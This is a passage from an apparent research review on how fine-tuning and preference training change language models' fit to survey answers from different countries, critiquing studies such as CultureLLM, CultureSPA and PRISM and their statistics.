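| Slovak | 0.249 | 0.306 | 0.286 |
| American | 0.288 | 0.293 | 0.348 |

Qwen's distance from Chinese respondents is the largest of the nine. Even when given a Chinese persona, it usually answered 7 or 8, while most real respondents chose numbers near the bottom of the scale.

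Chinese answers bunch at one end of the scale, so even a crude imitation of them scores well, and the survey distances do not show that Bielik and Gemma represent Chinese people better than they represent Americans. A program that always answered 1 would miss each Chinese respondent by that person's answer minus 1, so its survey distance would be (2.8 − 1) / 9, or 0.20. Always giving the most common American answer, 10, would score (10 − 6.7) / 9, or 0.37. Bielik's 0.173 for China is therefore only slightly better than a constant answer, while its 0.288 for the United States is much better than one.

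Comparing the models on one country at a time avoids this problem, because all three are measured against the same human answers. Bielik has the lowest distance for every country. It matches Americans' answers slightly better than Google's model does, and Chinese people's answers far better than Alibaba's model does. This suggests that Bielik has a general advantage on this question rather than a special closeness to Central Europe.

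Gemma's figures need caution because one of them contradicts Czolgowski and Iyasele's description of its answers. They write that Gemma answered 7 for nearly every persona, whatever the country. A model that always answered 7 would be at least (7 − 2.8) / 9, or 0.47, from the Chinese population, but the table gives 0.199. If the description is correct, Gemma would fit Chinese people about as badly as Qwen does.

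Bielik's home country is also hard to identify. Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2026) describe in *Bielik 11B v3* how they made it from Mistral 7B, a French model, by duplicating some of its layers and continuing its pretraining. About 54 per cent of the documents they added were Polish, 20.5 per cent English and 0.7 per cent Slovak. Some of the answers used for preference training came from DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. A poor fit with Slovaks is thus weak evidence about whether models favour their home population. A Polish sample would be better. A possible wider source is the 92-country joint dataset of the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, used in *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025).

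The evidence against a home advantage extends beyond this one question. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave ten Chinese and ten American models two questionnaires, one on moral values and one on whether 19 actions, such as divorce and euthanasia, can be justified. They compared each model's pattern of answers with those of thousands of Chinese and American people. On both questionnaires the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, although the second comparison excludes five models that refused some items. On the second questionnaire, this American lean was only about a tenth smaller in the Chinese models than in the American ones. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model it was Chinese, made little difference.

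The distribution of a population's answers also mattered on the moral questionnaire, where the average Chinese answers resembled those of individual Americans slightly more than those of individual Chinese people. A model that reproduced the Chinese average exactly could therefore look American. Haslett and colleagues checked for this and found that all 20 models leaned towards the Americans considerably more than the Chinese average did.

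It is unclear why Qwen answers this way. Czolgowski and Iyasele attribute it to preference training, in which annotators may have found moderately religious answers more polite than dismissive ones and so taught the model to avoid low numbers. This is plausible, but they did not test Qwen's base model, which would have shown whether it already avoided low numbers. In another family of models, supervised fine-tuning affected survey answers more than preference training did. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, followed Meta's Llama 3.1 70B through the post-training that turned it into a chat model called Tulu 3. The base model's answers to six survey questions had a standard deviation 1.22 times that of real people's answers. Supervised fine-tuning cut this ratio to 0.59, and preference training then raised it slightly to 0.64. These figures measure the spread of the answers,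 not their direction, so they do not refute the explanation for Qwen, but they are a reason not to assume that preference training is the cause.

### Who gained and who lost

Fine-tuning reduced the distance for all five of Bielik's American targets, by between 14.2 and 20.8 per cent. The average reduction was 16.8 per cent, from 0.342 to 0.284. The next table shows the change for everyone else, where a negative change means a better fit.

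| Model and personas | Number | Average change in distance | Improved | Worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik: American targets | 5 | −0.058 | 5 | 0 |
| Bielik: other Americans | 12 | +0.008 | 6 | 6 |
| Bielik: Slovaks | 23 | −0.032 | 20 | 3 |
| Bielik: Chinese | 23 | +0.077 | 3 | 20 |
| Qwen: Chinese targets | 5 | +0.082 | 1 | 4 |
| Qwen: other Chinese | 18 | +0.085 | 2 | 16 |
| Qwen: Slovaks | 23 | −0.001 | 9 | 10 |
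| Qwen: Americans | 17 | −0.047 | 15 | 1 |

Bielik's misfit for Chinese personas rose by 50.2 per cent. This figure is the average of each persona's percentage change, so personas with very small initial distances have a large effect on it. For instance, the distance for Chinese men over 65 with little education rose by 251 per cent to 0.439. The average distance itself rose from 0.173 to about 0.250, or by 45 per cent, which is still large.

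Before training, Bielik's five worst personas were all American, with a maximum distance of 0.365. Afterwards, the five worst were all Chinese, four of them over 65, with a maximum of 0.439. Czolgowski and Iyasele call this redistribution because the correction moved the misfit from one group to another. That term arguably understates the problem, since the average distance across all 63 personas rose by about 0.013. Even across the 17 American personas, including the targets, the average fell only from 0.288 to about 0.277.

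After training, the average distances for the three countries ranged from about 0.217 to 0.277, compared with 0.173 to 0.288 before. Much of that narrowing came from making the best-served country worse off, but a developer who looked only at the gap between countries could still call it progress. Evaluations of a correction should therefore report how far each group moved as well as how equal the groups became.

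Qwen's training failed to improve its fit to the Chinese personas it targeted. Four of the five fitted 13.5 to 24 per cent worse than before, and the fifth barely changed. Most of the other Chinese personas also fitted worse, while 15 of the 17 American ones fitted better, although the training data contained no Americans.

### How the overall test missed it

Czolgowski and Iyasele tested for side effects by comparing the distances of the 58 untargeted personas before and after training. The average rose by 0.019 for Bielik (p = 0.325) and by 0.012 for Qwen (p = 0.875). Neither increase was statistically significant, but these averages alone do not establish that the procedure was safe.

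For Bielik, changes in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The 23 Chinese personas lost 0.077 each, about 1.77 in total, while the 23 Slovak personas gained 0.032 each, about 0.74 in total. The untargeted American personas hardly moved. Spread over all 58 personas, the difference is 0.019. The opposite movements also made the individual changes vary widely, which raised the average change needed for statistical significance.

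The p-values also include a correction for running four tests, which multiplied each by four. Without it, Bielik's would have been about 0.08. The correction guards against reporting effects that arose by chance, but it also makes real effects easier to miss, which is the worse mistake in a search for harm. It also raised the p-value for the worsening on Qwen's targets from 0.024 to 0.094.

### Did one shift affect everyone?

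Czolgowski and Iyasele explain the redistribution by arguing that training on Americans taught Bielik to give higher numbers for every persona. In their account, this helped it with religious Americans and with Slovaks, whose average is close to the American average, and hurt it with secular Chinese people. They report that Bielik's fit worsened more for personas whose country differed more from the United States on the question (r = 0.57). But they measured that difference between national averages, so it takes only three values (0 for Americans, 0.3 for Slovaks and 3.9 for Chinese people), and the correlation amounts to a comparison of China with the other two countries.

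Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence that such training mostly changes a model's general habits in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*. They trained seven models on World Values Survey answers from 46 countries and tested them on countries or questions absent from the training. They then repeated the test with the country in each prompt replaced at random by another. If the models had learned mainly about particular countries, this should have removed most of the improvement. For Llama 3 8B, the average survey distance fell from 0.136 to 0.067 with the right countries and to 0.076 with the wrong ones, so nearly nine tenths of the gain did not depend on the country named. For the other six models, the share was about 60 to 90 per cent.

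Czolgowski and Iyasele's results show Qwen's answers to the question moving up after training, although they describe the training as a downward correction towards secular answers. They say this correction failed for the Chinese targets because earlier post-training resisted it, but helped with Americans. For Chinese men over 65 with a medium level of education, the distance rose from 0.637 to 0.723. When a model's answers are higher than a population's all along the scale, multiplying the distance by 9 gives the gap between the two averages. On that basis, Qwen's average answer for this persona was about 5.7 points too high before training and 6.5 points too high afterwards.

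An upward shift could explain both of Qwen's results, since it would move the model's answers further from those of the Chinese respondents and closer to those of the 39 per cent of Americans who answered 10. If so, training on American answers and training on Chinese answers pushed the two models in the same direction, and the cultural content of the examples may have mattered less than Czolgowski and Iyasele suppose. They take Bielik's improvement as proof that it learned transferable patterns of American culture, but after the same kind of training on Chinese answers, Qwen's answers became less like those of Chinese respondents.

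One possible cause is the form of the examples, each of which ended in a number. Haslett and colleagues note that some survey questions offer two answers, others four and others ten. A high number can mean strong agreement on one question and strong disagreement on another, so training on common answers about work or trust doesn't clearly teach a model where to place God on a scale. But it might change which numbers the model tends to produce. Training Bielik on the Chinese examples, or on American examples with the answers shuffled, would have tested this. Without such a comparison, neither model's change can be attributed to the culture in its training data.

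Czolgowski and Iyasele go too far when they also blame LoRA itself, arguing that its small added matrices cannot separate personas that need higher numbers from those that do not. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, applied LoRA to the same parts of the network with matrices half as wide, and their model learned to vary its answers by group. They trained it on 22 groups of Americans, defined by traits such as income, party and religion. When the prompt named one level of education, the model's answers differed more from those of people at another level the further apart the two levels were, as real people's answers do. The model did not show this pattern before fine-tuning. A more likely fault in the Polish and Chinese experiment is that each model was trained on examples from only one country. If every training prompt describes an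 American, nothing in the examples discourages the model from giving the same answers when asked to respond as a Chinese person.

### Training on the commonest answer

Another problem is that the examples contained only each group's most common answer, so a group split 40 to 35 between two answers looked the same as a unanimous one. But survey distance measures how closely a model reproduces the whole spread of answers.

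For the question about God, these two aims can conflict. If Bielik had learned perfectly to give the most common American answer, it would always say 10, and its distance from Americans as a whole would rise from 0.288 to about 0.37. If Qwen had learned perfectly to give the most common Chinese answer, it would always say 1, and its distance from Chinese people would fall from 0.436 to about 0.20. Perfect learning should therefore have worsened Bielik's score and greatly improved Qwen's. The opposite happened, which is further evidence that neither model generalized from its examples to the new question.

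Suh and colleagues measured the effect of this shortcut by training Llama 2 7B in two ways on the same American surveys and testing it on questions it had not seen. Its average distance was 0.173 before this training, 0.163 after training on each group's most common answer, and 0.106 after training on the full percentages for every answer. Two random samples of the same people would differ by about 0.031, so the first method closed about 7 per cent of the gap that a model could close, and the second closed 47 per cent.

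Using individual people's answers does not automatically solve the problem, because a model's survey distance can improve while its picture of a population, especially a non-Western one, becomes more uniform. Ziaei trained Tulu 3 on preference pairs built from the answers of respondents in 12 countries. Its survey distance improved from 0.69 to 0.55 on an unnormalised scale, but the standard deviation of its answers fell from 64 to 50 per cent of the human figure. The model kept 87 per cent of the human spread for Britain but only 11 per cent for Nigeria. When asked whether a man can be justified in beating his wife, it answered "never" for all 1,544 respondents, although the average Kenyan answer was 3.44 out of 10.

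Ziaei also tried rewarding a version of Qwen for each answer according to how many people in the country gave it. This discourages variety, because the model does best by always giving the most common answer. If 60 per cent of people answer 10 and 40 per cent answer 1, a model that copies those proportions earns 0.52 on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while a model that always answers 10 earns 0.60. In the experiment, the spread of Qwen's answers fell from 73 to 21 per cent of the spread among people.

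### How far the result carries

Czolgowski and Iyasele tested one question, which they chose because the three countries differ sharply on it. A shift towards higher numbers does the most damage where one population's answers are at the bottom of the scale, so the redistribution might be milder on a question about work or trust, and it might also go in a different direction. With only three countries, two of which have similar averages, the study cannot show how a correction would affect a population in between.

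The statistics for Bielik's targets make the evidence look stronger than it is. The improvement has a p-value of 0.002 after correction and an effect size of 4.4, where researchers usually call 0.8 large. Both figures are extreme because the five personas improved by similar amounts. But the personas share one trained model, one country and one test question, so the result shows only that this training run helped similar American personas to a similar degree. A second run or another question might give a different result.

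The contrast between the two models is also hard to interpret. Czolgowski and Iyasele suggest that Qwen, with 4 billion weights to Bielik's 11 billion, was too small to learn the correction. They acknowledge that it also had fewer examples, had different earlier training and started much further from its targets, at distances of 0.53 to 0.64 against 0.32 to 0.37 for Bielik. Any of these differences could explain Qwen's failure. A fair test of size would be to train a small and a large model from the same family on the same examples.

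The experiment also did not test balanced training. Bielik was trained only on data from Americans and Qwen only on data from Chinese people. The harm to Bielik's Chinese personas therefore suggests a risk in correcting a model for one population at a time, but it is not evidence against training on several cultures together. Czolgowski and Iyasele propose penalizing the model during training whenever its fit for untargeted groups gets worse. A simpler first step would be to train Bielik on equal numbers of Chinese, Slovak and American examples and compare the result with the same amount of training on American examples alone.

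Suh and colleagues come closest to the balanced-data side of that comparison. They gave each of their 22 American groups the same number of training examples, and every group closed between 38 and 54 per cent of its gap. They hypothesise that the equal shares explain why no group fell behind. However, all of their groups live in one country.

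## Fine-tuning on texts from many cultures at once

Since 2024, other teams have fine-tuned models on data from many countries or languages together, mainly to make them more useful outside the West. The models' answers usually matched survey responses more closely or were more accurate about the cultures in the data. But the teams did not test whether fine-tuning made the models' judgments of countries more even.

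### Fifty survey questions for nine cultures

Data on what people in many countries think is expensive to collect, so Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024), in *CultureLLM*, expanded a small set. They took 50 questions from the World Values Survey and paired each with the typical answer in each of nine cultures, defined by language. On whether men make better political leaders than women, for example, the English answer was "disagree" and the Arabic one "strongly agree". GPT-4 rephrased each question in five ways, then swapped some words for synonyms to make two versions of each. This produced 500 new questions (50 × 5 × 2), which kept the answers to the questions they were based on.

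Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 into nine separate models and one joint model. They tested the models on 59 datasets for detecting offensive language, hate speech, spam and similar content. These tests don't measure how closely a model's answers match survey data or how it judges countries. The separate models beat GPT-3.5 by 8.1 per cent on average and the joint model by just over 4 per cent. The joint model may have improved less because data from different cultures interfered with each other.

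Grouping people by language hides differences between countries that share one. The "Arabic" answers, for instance, are averages for Iraq and Jordan. The trained models also gave clear opinions where GPT-3.5's answers had weighed several views and included calls for respect. Li and colleagues count this as an improvement, but on a territorial dispute it could strengthen a bias toward one side.

### One model for 18 countries, or 18 models

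*Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Leng and colleagues, 2024) came to the opposite conclusion about joint training. Its method, CultureSPA, takes its training data from the model itself. Llama 3 8B wrote 1,000 new questions on each of 13 topics, such as religion, migration and corruption, using 260 World Values Survey questions as patterns. The team removed 153 faulty questions and had Llama answer the rest 19 times, once by default and once as a person from each of 18 countries. They kept a country answer only if it differed from the default one. If Llama called religion unimportant by default but very important as a Nigerian, the Nigerian answer went into the training data. This left 62,127 examples, about 27 per cent of the country answers.

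The results depended on which answers were selected for training. When Xu and colleagues trained Llama on the same number of answers that had not changed, it matched survey responses better only for some countries, such as Canada, Britain, Australia and the Netherlands, and considerably worse in Asia and Africa. Training a model on its default answers with many countries' names attached can therefore strengthen its Western lean.

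CultureSPA's data is not balanced by volume. Llama changed its answers most for Asian and African countries and least for the United States, so few of the examples are American. The data also contains no new information from any of these countries, since an answer "as an Ethiopian" is only Llama's prediction of what an Ethiopian would say.

The study measured survey fit. For each World Values Survey question, let a be the most common answer in a country and r the model's answer when told to be from that country. D is the largest value that the square root can take:

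score = 100 × ( 1 − √[ Σ (a − r)² ] / D )

A score of 100 means the model always gives the most common answer. Because the formula squares the differences, one answer that is four steps off lowers the score as much as 16 answers that are one step off. Like the training data in the Polish and Chinese experiment, the score does not reflect how people divide between answers.

Without fine-tuning, Llama scored 66.22 on average. The table compares one model fine-tuned on all 18 countries with 18 models fine-tuned on one country each, using different shares of the data.

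| Share of the data | 18 separate models | One joint model |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 66.19 | 65.52 |
| 40% | 65.75 | 66.47 |
| 60% | 66.23 | 66.56 |
| 80% | 66.44 | 66.63 |
| 100% | 66.75 | 67.29 |

With all the data, the joint model was ahead of the separate models by 0.54 points. Xu and colleagues suggest that it learned how cultures relate to each other. But the separate models' score fell by 0.44 when their data doubled from 20 to 40 per cent, so a difference of half a point may be noise. The joint model also saw about 18 times as many examples as the average separate model, so its lead may come from more practice at answering survey questions. Cao and colleagues found that most of the gain from such training did not depend on which country the prompt named. Ruling out the effect of practice would require a model trained on 62,000 examples from a single country.

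Fine-tuning also raised the score less than a better prompt did. Llama without fine-tuning scored 67.50 when the prompt told it to consider which cultures are similar to the one in question and which are different, slightly above the joint model with the ordinary prompt. The highest score, 69.11, came from the fine-tuned model when the prompt included both this instruction and five real survey answers from the country. The same prompt gave 67.66 without fine-tuning.

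The joint model redistributed fit among countries less than the Polish model did. Fit improved for 14 of the 18 countries and fell by at most 1.45 points for Germany, China, New Zealand and Ethiopia. But the joint model did not reduce the West's advantage. The seven Western countries (the United States, Canada, Britain, the Netherlands, Germany, Australia and New Zealand) gained 1.2 points on average, and the other eleven gained 1.0. A variant in which Llama had to compare related cultures while producing the training answers did reduce that advantage. The non-Western countries gained 2.3 points on average and the Western countries gained 1.0, and China's score rose by 1.9 instead of falling.

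General ability hardly changed. The joint model's score went from 67.61 to 67.69 on MMLU (a test of academic knowledge), from 79.30 to 77.94 on school mathematics, and from 67.84 to 69.13 on following instructions. Four times as much training data raised the cultural score only to 67.53.

The disagreement about joint training remains open because the two teams used different models, data and tests. Joint training is still the more relevant design for correcting the imprint, because most chatbots serve users everywhere with a single model, and a separate model for each country might only reproduce that country's view of its rivals. But all of CultureSPA's cultural scores come from prompts that assign a nationality, so they do not show how the model answers when none is assigned.

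### When better fit makes cultures look alike

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, came closer to testing balance simply as equal amounts of data. They fine-tuned six models on the survey answers of 20 people from each of 14 countries, then tested them on 80 other people per country. Survey fit improved in every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100.

They also measured how much a model's answers differed when it played people from different countries, as a percentage of the largest possible difference. For real people, the figure was 37.9%, which would put two people from different countries about one and a half steps apart on a question with five ordered options. The last column of the table shows the result of training without the American and Australian respondents.

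| Model | Before training | Trained on 14 countries | Without US and Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 5.0 |

After training, every model gave much more similar answers for different countries, and leaving out two Western countries did not prevent this. The models also chose the most common human answer more often than people do.

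The human figure exaggerates the gap somewhat, because it includes differences between individuals as well as between countries. A model that gave its best single guess for each person would score below 37.9 even if it understood every country perfectly. This effect does not explain why the models' scores fell from their own earlier levels. Uniform answers are also not evidence that a model judges countries evenly.

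CultureSPA had the opposite effect on differences between countries. It made Llama separate a mostly Western group of countries from the rest more clearly, as real survey answers do. This may be because Xu and colleagues kept only answers that changed with the country, whereas Zhang and colleagues used people's answers as they were. Nobody has compared the two kinds of data on the same model.

In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked whether other kinds of text would keep cultures apart better than survey answers do. They trained a separate LoRA add-on for each of ten cultures, rather than one on all ten jointly, and tested every add-on on every culture's texts. As in CultureLLM, the task was to recognise offensive language. For each culture, they divided its own add-on's score on its texts by the best score any add-on achieved on them, then averaged the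 ten ratios. For example, if the Korean add-on scores 30 on Korean texts and the best add-on, the Turkish one, scores 40, Korea's ratio is 0.75.

With survey data alone, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.76, so add-ons for other cultures often did better than the right one. Adding NormAd, a collection of everyday situations and the social norms that apply to them, raised Llama's figure to 0.89, Gemma 2's from 0.81 to 0.83, and Qwen 2.5's from 0.92 to 0.94. Wikipedia articles about each culture helped only Llama, and only slightly. Combining all three sources left Llama at 0.76 and lowered the other two models' figures, so the abstract's claim that such narratives "consistently" improve distinctiveness is too strong.

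If all ten add-ons behaved identically, each would tie for the best score on every culture, and the average on this measure would be a perfect 1. Qwen's high figures might therefore mean either that its add-ons are distinct or that they hardly differ.

The evidence that survey training damages factual knowledge is similarly mixed. On MMLU, the average score of Llama's chat version fell from 45.4 to 42.8 after training on survey answers, but rose to 50.4 when the data also included NormAd and to 52.6 with all three sources. With NormAd alone it dropped to 19.6, and Gemma's dropped to 8.1. Random guessing between four options would score about 25, so these low scores probably reflect answers in the wrong format rather than lost knowledge. Adilazuarda and colleagues also attribute much of the improvement on offensive language to better instruction-following. After survey training, 11 per cent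 of the answers from Llama's chat version were unusable, down from 21 per cent.

### Training on facts about many countries

Surveys record opinions, but a model may also lack basic facts about a country. In *CulFiT*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2025) tried to fill such gaps with data drawn evenly from more than 100 countries. They used a language model to turn existing statements about customs into questions with reference answers. The model being trained answered the same questions, and the team split both sets of answers into single facts to find what the model had missed or got wrong. They then trained the model to produce the reference answer when given its own answer and a critique of it. The data contained about 45,000 examples in 24 languages. Afterward, the team did preference training on 16,334 pairs.

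This mainly improved cultural knowledge. On CulturalBench, a multiple-choice test made by other researchers, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 66.5 to 73.1 per cent and Qwen 2.5 7B from 68.9 to 72.9. Scores on three tests of general reasoning also rose slightly. Feng and colleagues also measured survey fit with 24 questions about values. The distance between the models' answers and people's fell by 23 per cent for Llama and 11 per cent for Qwen.

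Sampling cultures evenly did not produce equal gains. On questions about everyday life in 16 countries and regions, each model improved in 15. But Llama gained 6.8 points for Britain and only 0.6 for Nigeria, and the gap between the United States and Ethiopia barely narrowed, from 74.2 to 73.1 points. Feng and colleagues credit the even sampling with reducing cultural bias, but they did not train a version on an uneven sample for comparison. They did show that the critiques and the extra languages helped. On their own test, the trained Llama scored 72.9, compared with 68.6 when trained without the critiques and 70.8 when trained only on English data.

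Text about customs can also carry political judgements. One reference answer in the team's test compares rules on the hijab in Gaza, Iran, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. It calls the Unified Leadership, which led the first Palestinian uprising, a "jihadist group", although it consisted mainly of secular factions. A language model wrote this answer, and choosing a balanced set of countries does nothing to prevent such errors.

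In *AlignCultura*, Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared finished models on how helpful, harmless and honest their answers to cultural questions were. About half of the 1,500 questions and answers in their English dataset concern festivals. Language models graded the answers. Qwen3 8B, which had no special cultural training, made at least one cultural error, such as stereotyping, in 55 per cent of its answers, compared with 41 per cent for CultureLLM and 36 per cent for CulturePark, which was trained on invented conversations between people of different cultures.

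These differences do not measure the effect of cultural training, because they are not between the same model before and after it. Claude 3 Opus, a general-purpose model, had the best overall score, 50.3 against CulturePark's 49.1, so some of the advantage over Qwen may come from general ability.

### Why equal amounts of data may not be enough

Equal amounts of data will have unequal effects if some of it teaches a model better than the rest. Masoud, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness*, looked for features that predict how much a dataset will help. They collected 9 Arabic, 10 Japanese and 13 Chinese datasets, fine-tuned three models on each one separately, and tested the models on cultural knowledge, values and norms. They also measured each dataset's vocabulary range, its repetitiveness and how similar its examples were in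 meaning, then condensed these measurements into three scores.

No single score predicted success for every model and test. Llama's results on one Arabic knowledge test correlated most with a score that mainly reflects meaning (r = 0.85). Mistral's results on Arabic exam questions correlated most with a score that mainly reflects variety of wording (r = 0.82). Some of these correlations may be accidental. With nine datasets, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant, and about five of the roughly 100 correlations the team could calculate for Arabic would do so by chance.

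A second experiment, by Masoud and colleagues, gives better evidence. It compared models trained on high- or low-scoring examples with models trained on the same number of random examples. Choosing examples by score improved the results in Arabic and Japanese, but the score that helped was different for each language, and the Chinese results were weak. A developer who gave each country 10,000 examples could therefore still teach the model much more about some countries than others.

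The rest of post-training can also weaken the effect of a balanced dataset. For *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the AI company Cohere used a language model to label cultural content in 5.6 million training examples and user conversations. They found such content in 65 per cent of the web documents they sampled for pretraining, 12 per cent of the prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 18 per cent of those for preference training and 0.8 per cent of those for reasoning training. They describe a steady decline, although the share rises from supervised fine-tuning to preference training.

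Cultural content is less common in the post-training data than in the web documents mainly because so much of the post-training data is mathematics, which makes up about 42 per cent of the fine-tuning sample and 89 per cent of the reasoning sample. The method probably exaggerates the fall. The labelling covered whole web documents but only the prompts in post-training data, and a longer text has more chances to mention something cultural. The sample of web documents also gave small languages far more weight than they have on the web. Fine-tuning data can have a high share of cultural content, since 68 per cent of the prompts in Aya, a fine-tuning dataset written by volunteers around the world, had some.

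Adding languages brought in more places but did not raise the overall share of cultural content, and some places still appeared far more often than others. Among the 50 places that appeared most often in the cultural web documents, only one was in Africa and one in South America. Balancing data by language also does not balance it by country. Spain accounted for 32 per cent of the Spanish-language cultural documents with an identified location and Mexico for 13 per cent, although Mexico has more than twice as many people.

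Sahu and colleagues then tried two remedies on small multilingual models, testing cultural knowledge, social norms and stereotypes. In the first, they trained a finished model further on only the cultural part of a general dataset. Its score on social norms rose by only 0.2 points, while its score on cultural knowledge fell by 0.8 and on mathematics by 5. In the second, they trained a base model on the whole dataset, with examples labelled by culture, place and subject. Compared with the same training without labels, this raised the score on social norms by 8 points and on stereotypes by 6, but lowered cultural knowledge by 1. Labelling may therefore preserve cultural differences with less loss of other abilities than discarding the other data. The labels do not separate disputes between states from food or festivals, so the study cannot show how much of the cultural content bears on the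 geopolitical imprint.

### The missing test of how models judge countries

None of these eight studies reports testing how a model judges one country against another before and after balanced training. The closest measures are a test of stereotypes about social groups and the political part of the World Values Survey, which includes a question about whether it is good to have a strong leader who can ignore parliament.

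Such a test would need little new work, because Feng, Zhang, Adilazuarda and their colleagues all fine-tuned the chat version of Qwen 2.5 7B. Bladon and Bent found a clear preference for China in that model. Researchers could repeat their measurement on the fine-tuned versions and on a copy of Qwen trained for just as long on data from one country.

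## Training on preferences collected in many countries

The datasets in the previous section mostly gave models answers to copy. Preference training uses choices between answers, so its effect depends on who chooses and which answers they are offered. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) examined how post-training affected four chat models built on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They compared the models' answers to 245 survey questions on global issues with those of people in seven countries.

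The base version of Llama 2 agreed with Nigerians more than with Americans, by 2.5 percentage points, but Llama 2 Chat agreed more with Americans, by 3.5 points. The gap in agreement between Americans and Jordanians grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points in Americans' favor, and the gap between Americans and Chinese people grew from 1.4 to 3.1. The gaps with Germans and Australians did not change significantly. The other chat models shifted in similar ways. Preference training may not be the only cause. Meta never released the version of Llama 2 Chat that existed between supervised fine-tuning and preference training, so the effects of the two stages cannot be separated. Three of the four models learned from GPT-4's choices rather than people's, so a model can come to agree more with Americans even if no Americans annotated its data.

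A later study with much wider coverage, *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026), measured how well models reproduce survey answers in 59 countries and how evenly that accuracy is spread among them. Preference training did not systematically improve either. Models generally kept more of their accuracy when people, rather than AI, labelled the training data.

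### How choices become a training signal

Each choice among candidate answers gives one or more pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. A reward model, the separate model that learns to predict such choices, gives each answer a score, r. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, use the standard formula for turning two scores into a prediction, the Bradley-Terry model:

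P(X chosen over Y) = e^r(X) / [ e^r(X) + e^r(Y) ]

The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores. If X scores 2 and Y scores 1, the formula predicts that people will choose X 73 per cent of the time. The penalty in training is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's choice. Here it is 0.31 if the annotator chose X and 1.31 if the annotator chose Y, so choices that the model rated as unlikely change the scores most.

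When developers then train the chat model on these scores, a second term keeps it close to its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative, skips the reward model and raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. If either method worked perfectly, the effect on a pair of answers would be:

log-odds after training = log-odds before + [ r(X) − r(Y) ] / β

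The number β sets how firmly training holds the model to its starting point, and a smaller β allows a larger change.

The candidate answers can introduce a national bias, just as the mix of annotators can. If every answer takes the same side in a dispute, choosing between them cannot teach the model the other side's view.

### How one reward model ranked countries

Ryan and colleagues also tested the reward model used to train Starling, one of the four chat models they studied. They collected 554 questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit, such as which country has the best flag. For each question, they used the reward model to score the same answer with each of 181 countries filled in, then ranked the countries by score. They reversed the ranking for unflattering questions, such as which country people never want to visit.

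The reward model, which had learned from GPT-4's rankings of answers, ranked only Morocco above the United States on average. For the 21 countries in a Gallup poll of Americans, its ranking closely matched the public's, with a correlation of 0.93 for the 2017 poll and 0.85 for the 2023 one. Britain, Canada and Japan came near the top and North Korea at the bottom.

Starling, the chat model trained with these scores, did not reproduce the ranking. When Ryan and colleagues ranked countries by the probability each chat model assigned to the completed answers, Starling's ranking resembled those of other models built on Mistral 7B and had little in common with its reward model's. They conclude that the chat model keeps the views of its base model if the prompts used in preference training include no questions about countries.

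That conclusion may be too strong, because this test could miss a real shift. The probability of a sentence also depends on how common the country's name is, and preference training would hardly change that. Bladon and Bent, who made models choose directly between two countries, did find shifts in post-training. But the point about prompts also matters for attempts to correct the imprint, since annotators' choices may rarely concern geopolitics.

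### Widening the range of answers

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to collect preferences from around the world. In the study, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with 21 models and rated 68,371 answers. Preferences differed by region. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and a Llama model of the same size ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia. These regional differences are uncertain because rankings based on only 100 people varied a lot by chance. All the participants spoke English, and more than 40 per cent came from the United States or Britain.

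Meta's Community Alignment dataset is larger, and about 66 per cent of its comparisons are in languages other than English. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025). At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where annotators disagree. A subset of 2,215 annotators is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity within each country. But no annotators were in China, Russia or the Arab countries, so the dataset lacks one or both sides of many of the disputes in which researchers have found an imprint.

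Before collecting the preference data, the team tested whether models' usual answers vary enough to reveal what people want. They surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries, using everyday prompts such as requests for travel or writing help. For each prompt, people chose among four answers: two written to reflect opposite values, a balanced one, and a standard answer from Llama. The values were traditional or secular, and focused on security or on self-expression.

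People's choices varied widely within every country, but the 21 models tested on the same prompts in English gave almost exclusively secular and self-expressive answers. Only 41 per cent of people's scores were at or above the lowest model score on both scales. When a model wrote four answers independently, at least one was traditional only 15 per cent of the time, on average. A grieving person who wants religious comfort cannot express that preference if all four answers are secular.

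To make the candidate answers more varied, the researchers used negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes similar ones less likely to appear in the same set. They asked one model to write all four answers in a set together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." This raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60 per cent, and the share with a security-focused one from 30 to 53 per cent. For the opening prompts in Community Alignment, three of the four candidates came from this method and the fourth was Llama's standard answer.

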